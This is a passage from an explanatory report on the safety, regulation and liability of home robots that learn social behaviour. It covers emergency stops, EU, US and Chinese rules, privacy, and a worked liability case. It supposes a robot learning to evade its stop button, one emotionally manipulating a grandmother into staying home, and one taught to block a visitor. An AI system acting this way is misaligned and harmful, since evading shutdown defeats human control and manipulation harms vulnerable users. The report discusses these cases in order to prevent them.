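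### Stopping the robot

In March 2026, a dancing humanoid at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked things off a table while staff struggled to hold it. Employees said a colleague had started a high-energy routine by mistake, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). The restaurant said a customer had asked for the robot to come closer, into a tight space, according to TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue*. TechSpot describes video of one employee holding on to the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in an app.

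A robot that keeps learning needs a reliable emergency stop even more than one that doesn't, because people can't always predict what it will do. A phone app is too slow. If unlocking the phone and finding the right screen takes ten seconds, a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second will have covered 14 metres. The app may also depend on a connection that has failed. A columnist in Mint describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection at a Beijing show in 2026, fell on its back and kept jerking until staff pinned it down and switched it off. She argues for a hardware switch that doesn't rely on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's own software to cut the power to its moving parts.

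Cutting a robot's power can itself be dangerous. A two-legged robot may collapse on the person who pressed the button, and an arm without power drops whatever it is holding. The helper robot has wheels, so it can brake, hold its arms still for a moment, lower its load and then cut the power. A separate circuit should time this sequence and cut the power anyway if the robot hasn't finished within, say, two seconds. A humanoid needs to lower its body before the power is cut. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an Agility Robotics machine that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it could block the way out in a narrow care home corridor.

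The maker must ensure that the robot doesn't learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a finished round of vacuuming is worth 10 points and an interrupted one 0, and the father interrupts half the rounds when he is at home. Vacuuming then scores 5 on average when he is there and 10 when he is out. The robot may learn to wait until he leaves, but could also learn to keep its stop button facing the wall. If the maker leaves interrupted rounds out of the calculation, both scores are 10 and the robot gains nothing by avoiding the father. The robot can ask him later why he stopped it, and learn from his answer. The simulated households should include people who often press the button, so that testers can see whether any copies of the robot start to keep out of their reach.

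The button has to be large, visible and low enough for the six-year-old and somebody in a wheelchair to reach. The grandmother may also need one on a cord round her neck, but it has to work by radio, so it can't replace the one on the robot. The family should practise with both every month, while the robot is moving and carrying something unbreakable.

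## Meeting legal duties and assigning liability

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law specifically for robots that learn social behaviour, so makers have to work out their duties from laws on product safety, AI, privacy and injury. China plans an ethics standard specifically for humanoid robots but hasn't written it yet.

### May the maker sell it?

In the EU, a maker puts a CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the relevant safety laws. For most robots the main law will be the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the ways the machine is designed to change. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Where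 relevant, it must also respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why, though this duty to explain does not extend to passers-by.

If a robot uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, such as recognising people so that it can keep its distance, an independent body has to assess the robot. Makers should freeze the learned program before sale anyway, and they could then argue that it no longer evolves. An inspector might reject this argument because the program still came from machine learning.

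A home robot may also fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners, that are already covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The helper robot seems closer to machinery because it lifts things, works around a frail person and goes out into the street, but its maker should settle the question with the authorities early.

The AI Act (2024/1689) has stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the law requires an independent assessment. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these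 must apply by 2 August 2028.

The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They also have to reflect a rule on feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning produces biased results that influence what it learns next. The robot that distrusted a care worker was in such a loop because its distrust kept it from testing anything she told it.

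The Omnibus also clarifies that software providing only convenience or user assistance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody's health or safety. A maker might call medication reminders user assistance, but they could still count as a safety component because a wrong reminder could lead to a double dose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes against the original Act, which helps in checking older summaries.

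| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act duty to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
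| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for emotion recognition and other listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products, and their equivalents for machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Technical standards can help a maker show that it meets these laws. The best-known standard for home robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots: mobile servants, devices that physically assist a person, and machines that carry people. It excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. NEO's listed top speed of 6.2 metres per second, about 22 km/h, is above that limit. The standards committee has been working on a revision for service robots in general, so a buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to.

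ISO 13482 mainly covers physical hazards, such as collisions and falling loads, including those a robot causes by making a wrong decision. A robot could comply with it and still disbelieve people with an accent, or talk the grandmother out of seeing her friends. Sárosi found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Work on a standard for humanoid training data began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets*. ISO's published scope covers datasets from planning to retirement, including their quality, security and privacy. Such a standard could make it easier to tell whose habits a robot has learned, but it wouldn't define which habits are acceptable.

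On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids and gave the public until 9 December to comment (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Hindustan Times calls these draft rules, while Global Times calls them a proposal to develop a standard. Global Times's description matches the notice, which lists projects that still need approval. The confusion may come from an attachment marked as a draft for comment, which is a draft of the plan, not of any standard.

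ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the drafters of the ethics standard will have 18 months, so the text may not be ready until the middle of 2028. The drafters include the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, which will have to follow the standard. In August the ministry also proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

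From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence to ship certain legged robots from China, as well as specified joints, software and technologies, Global Times reports. A family abroad that orders one of these robots should ask whether the licence also covers future software updates.

In the United States, manufacturers generally don't need approval before selling a home robot, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq concludes that the country has no coherent set of rules for these robots.

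A robot that can legally be sold may still need separate permission to use the pavement. Virginia passed the first American state law on pavement delivery robots in 2017, and other states followed. Such laws typically limit speed and weight and require robots to give way to pedestrians. In Europe, whether a robot may use the pavement depends on national and local traffic rules. Pavement rules are the main legal protection for bystanders whom a robot inconveniences but doesn't injure. Someone who crosses the road to avoid a pushy robot can't claim compensation for an injury, but can report the robot to the city if its permit requires it to give way.

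### What must it disclose, and how may it influence people?

Under the AI Act, makers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. A talking robot on wheels is obviously a machine, but a visitor can't see whether a program or a remote operator is choosing its words. The Act requires the maker to disclose the AI, but not the remote operator. Data protection law partly fills this gap, because a company that collects personal data must tell people how it uses the data and who receives it.

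China's planned ethics standard includes a stricter rule, which press reports describe differently. ABC Color reports that robots would reveal their identity when switched on. Eastern Eye reports that they would do so every time they are switched on and repeat it periodically. The Chinese wording in Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) translates most closely as "continuously indicate the robot's identity once switched on", which agrees with Global Times. If the final text keeps that wording, a permanent light or label might be enough, and the robot wouldn't have to interrupt a conversation to say it's a robot.

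American states have begun by regulating chatbots. New York requires AI companions to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California requires reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. A robot that remembers earlier conversations and maintains a relationship with its user may fall under both laws. Someone with a failing memory may need the reminder more than most, so the maker could offer it everywhere.

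The AI Act's bans deal with influence more directly. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another covers exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The robot gets more conversation by telling the grandmother "It's raining, and I'll miss you", though nobody programmed it to keep her at home. The second ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so the company couldn't simply plead good intentions. One missed afternoon probably isn't significant harm, but six months of refused invitations might be, especially if her friends stop calling. Unless someone keeps count of the invitations she refuses, the ban will apply too late to prevent that harm.

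Design rules can apply before a robot harms anyone. According to Eastern Eye, guidelines from China's science ministry discourage developers from designing robots to maximise the time people spend with them or to deepen emotional attachment. An inspector could look for such designs before delivery by checking what the robot's learning signal rewards. But the ministry only discourages these designs, and a maker could appear to comply by rewarding the robot for users' smiles instead of the time they spend with it.

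The planned MIIT standard would be mandatory. It would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence, limit "excessive" companionship and require a one-touch way to turn off the emotional mode. Users would have to give confirmation before any intimate physical contact. The effect of the companionship limit would depend on how the drafters define "excessive". A limit on hours would be easy to check but could cut off somebody who has no one else to talk to, while a limit based on harm would need evidence like that from a trial with an agreed end. Eastern Eye also reports that the ministry doesn't want basic companionship put behind paywalls, which would affect toys that limit how much users can talk to them for free.

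China's rules on AI companions for children took effect in July 2026. Hindustan Times reports that companies may not offer minors any companion services, while Eastern Eye describes a ban on virtual romantic relationships. The difference matters for a helper robot that chats with a six-year-old, so its maker would have to check the official rules.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is a high-risk use, and an organisation that uses it has to inform the people exposed to it. A care home robot could therefore infer a resident's emotions from their face under strict conditions, but not a nurse's. If both are in the room, the robot has to distinguish between them and analyse only the resident's face.

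Under the Act, detecting a frown or a raised voice does not by itself count as emotion recognition. A robot can probably note that the father frowned when his son crossed the carpet and use this as evidence of a rule. It is less clear that the robot may store the conclusion that the father was angry. This is a reason to design robots that record what people did and ask them later what they meant.

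The Omnibus lists the few articles of the AI Act that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the list omits both the bans and the duty to disclose. This hardly matters for a separate program that stops the robot from hitting people, because that program doesn't talk. But if one model controls both safe movement and conversation, a literal reading would exempt it from the ban on manipulation because it is dangerous enough to count as high-risk. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that, and a court might well reject the reading. The maker should use separate programs for safe movement and conversation, and apply the ban to whatever talks.

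### What may it record?

EU data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a family whose robot films their own living room. It does apply to the company if recordings reach its servers or remote operators. The exemption probably doesn't cover the family when the robot films in public, such as on the way to the pharmacy. In the 2014 Ryneš case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man whose home security camera also filmed the street couldn't rely on the household exemption.

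Bystanders then have rights even without a contract. They can ask what data the company holds about them and, in many cases, object to its use or have it erased. Those rights are hard to use when a person doesn't know whose robot went past, or when the company doesn't know which of 10,000 recordings shows that person. The robot should therefore display a contact address and an identification number. With the number, the time and the place, the company could find the recording without running face recognition on everybody. The unique, tamper-proof identifier planned in China could serve the same purpose if makers put it where people can see it.

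EU law treats facial data that identifies a person as especially sensitive, so the company will usually need explicit consent to use face recognition. The grandmother can consent for herself, but a robot that looks for her in a crowd has to compare her face with everyone else's, and the others haven't agreed to that. Outdoors, it would be safer for her to carry a small radio tag that the robot can follow.

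In the United States, legal duties depend heavily on the state. The Mondaq article counts about 20 state privacy frameworks, none of them designed for a machine that continuously films and maps a home. Robot makers have most reason to fear the Illinois law, which requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers such as face scans and sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If a robot scanned 30 visitors to one household without consent, the claims would total $30,000 to $150,000. Under a 2024 amendment, scanning the same person repeatedly in the same way counts as only one violation. In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions under the Illinois law over AI companies' use of voice recordings, and the article argues that the same reasoning would extend to home robots.

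Consent forms work least well for visitors. A federal rule requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. The six-year-old's parents can consent for him when they set up the robot, but not for the friend who comes to play. California also generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and a remote operator may hear the grandmother's friend describing her illness. The simplest solution is a guest mode that stops recording and remote sessions until the visitor has agreed or left. It would also stop the robot from learning from visitors, but that is a small loss.

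The planned Chinese standard would require informed consent, encrypted storage of biometric data and automatic protection in private settings. It isn't yet clear whose consent is needed when several people share a room, or whether "private settings" means bathrooms or every home.

### Who answers for what it learned?

If a robot injures somebody, the EU and the United States both let the victim claim compensation from the maker, whether or not the victim bought the robot. They differ on how much the maker can blame the people who taught the robot.

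The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software as well as physical goods. An injured person can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless, but must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

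The directive's introduction, which guides courts but isn't binding, goes further and states that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, including updates, that the maker still controls. This defence is therefore weak for a company that regularly updates its robots.

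If a robot's maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the maker's representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sometimes claim from the company that handled the delivery. The supplier of a defective component, such as a language model, may be liable too.

American law offers three main routes, and the Mondaq article argues that learned behaviour fits none of them neatly.

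| Claim | What is wrong with the robot | When learned behaviour might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design is unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer one was practicable | The maker let people's reactions change something that should have been fixed |
| Manufacturing defect | This robot differs from the maker's own design | A limit on learning failed to load on this one machine |
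| Failure to warn | The maker didn't give adequate warning of a risk | Nobody told the owners what their corrections could teach |

The article raises the question of what "design" a victim can challenge when a neural network rewrites itself after the sale. A lawyer can attack the maker's choices of learning signal, learning speed and limits like any other part of a design. Those choices can stay the same even if the robot's behaviour changes every week. Describing the network as rewriting itself also exaggerates what current robots do. Many changes reach them as company updates, and in those cases the company designed the new version.

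Identifying the right company may take longer. The article lists the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the underlying AI model, the firm that combined the two, and the owner who gave an ambiguous command. If a remote operator was steering at the time, the claim may concern an employee's ordinary carelessness rather than the robot's learning. A lawyer therefore first needs to know who or what was in control.

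### A visitor falls

Suppose the family leases a new helper robot in February 2027. Door-to-door sellers have been bothering the grandmother, so for four months somebody scolds the robot whenever it moves aside for a caller and praises it when it stays put. In June the grandmother's friend comes to tea. The 15-year-old has let her in, but the robot rolls across the hall to block her. It doesn't touch her, but she steps back, trips over the doorstep and breaks her wrist. Assume her losses are 100,000 euros in Europe or 100,000 dollars in the United States.

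Under the EU directive, the elderly visitor can claim from the maker even though she has no contract with it. Her lawyer would argue that people are entitled to expect a home robot not to block a visitor like her, however often somebody has scolded it. The maker would reply that the family taught it to, but the directive doesn't let a maker reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also contributed to the harm. The maker would have to pay her and could then try to recover some of the money from the family under national law.

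Her own conduct could reduce her compensation. If she had tried to climb over the robot and a court put 10% of the blame on her, she might get 90,000 euros. The maker could also argue that the robot stopped two metres away and she tripped on her own. The dispute would then be about whether the robot caused the fall, and the robot's position log would matter more than anything it had learned.

She doesn't have that log, but the maker probably does. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The company and the family should preserve the log and the robot's current version as soon as they hear of the fall, before anybody rolls the robot back. A privacy rule that deletes video after a week can stay if it has an exception for accidents.

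In most American states, she would probably start with design defect. Her lawyer could propose a safer design in which the robot always backs away when somebody comes through a door. Suppose this rule costs $10 per robot to add and makes each robot worth $20 less, because it can no longer deter sellers. Without the rule, one robot in 1,000 causes a fall that costs $100,000, an average of $100 per robot. Avoiding that $100 risk would cost $30, so a jury could well find the original design unreasonable.

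The maker would answer that the robot had no defect when it left the factory. American law usually requires the victim to prove that it did. Her best reply is that the robot was defective from the start because it had no limit to stop users from training it to block people, even though it didn't begin blocking them until June.

A manufacturing claim would work only if this robot differed from its design. Suppose the design includes a rule against blocking people, and all the other robots obey it. If a failed installation left the rule out of this one, she needn't show that the design was bad or the maker careless. Failure to warn is a weaker claim here. The maker could have told the family that scolding the robot for moving aside might teach it to block guests, and they might have stopped. But the friend would never have seen the warning, and a maker that knows about the danger can usually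 remove it. The claim would be stronger if other families had already reported blocked visitors and the company had told nobody.

Many states divide damages according to fault. For example, a jury might put 60% of the blame on the maker, 30% on the family and 10% on the visitor.

| | Maker pays the visitor | Family pays the visitor | If the family can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | 90,000 | 0, though the maker may seek a share | She still gets 90,000 |
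| US state where each pays only its own share | 60,000 | 30,000 | She gets 60,000 |
| US state where she can collect everything from either | Up to 90,000 | Up to 90,000, but no more than 90,000 in total | She still gets 90,000 |

The family's share of the liability would depend on what they knew. Parents who wanted sellers kept out may not have known that the robot would treat a friend the same way. Their position would be worse if they had laughed when it blocked the postman the week before. A court might also ask why an adult let the six-year-old do half the scolding. The family isn't the manufacturer under the EU directive, but the friend could still sue them for negligence under national law if she preferred, or if the maker had gone bankrupt.

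If she doesn't want to sue the grandmother's family, their insurance becomes important. The Mondaq article suggests that an American homeowner's policy might pay for a visitor's injury but probably not for the robot recording them without permission. The maker's product liability policy may not have been written with changes after the sale in mind, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. A buyer should ask the home insurer in writing whether the policy covers injuries caused by a robot's learned behaviour, and keep the answer with the lease.
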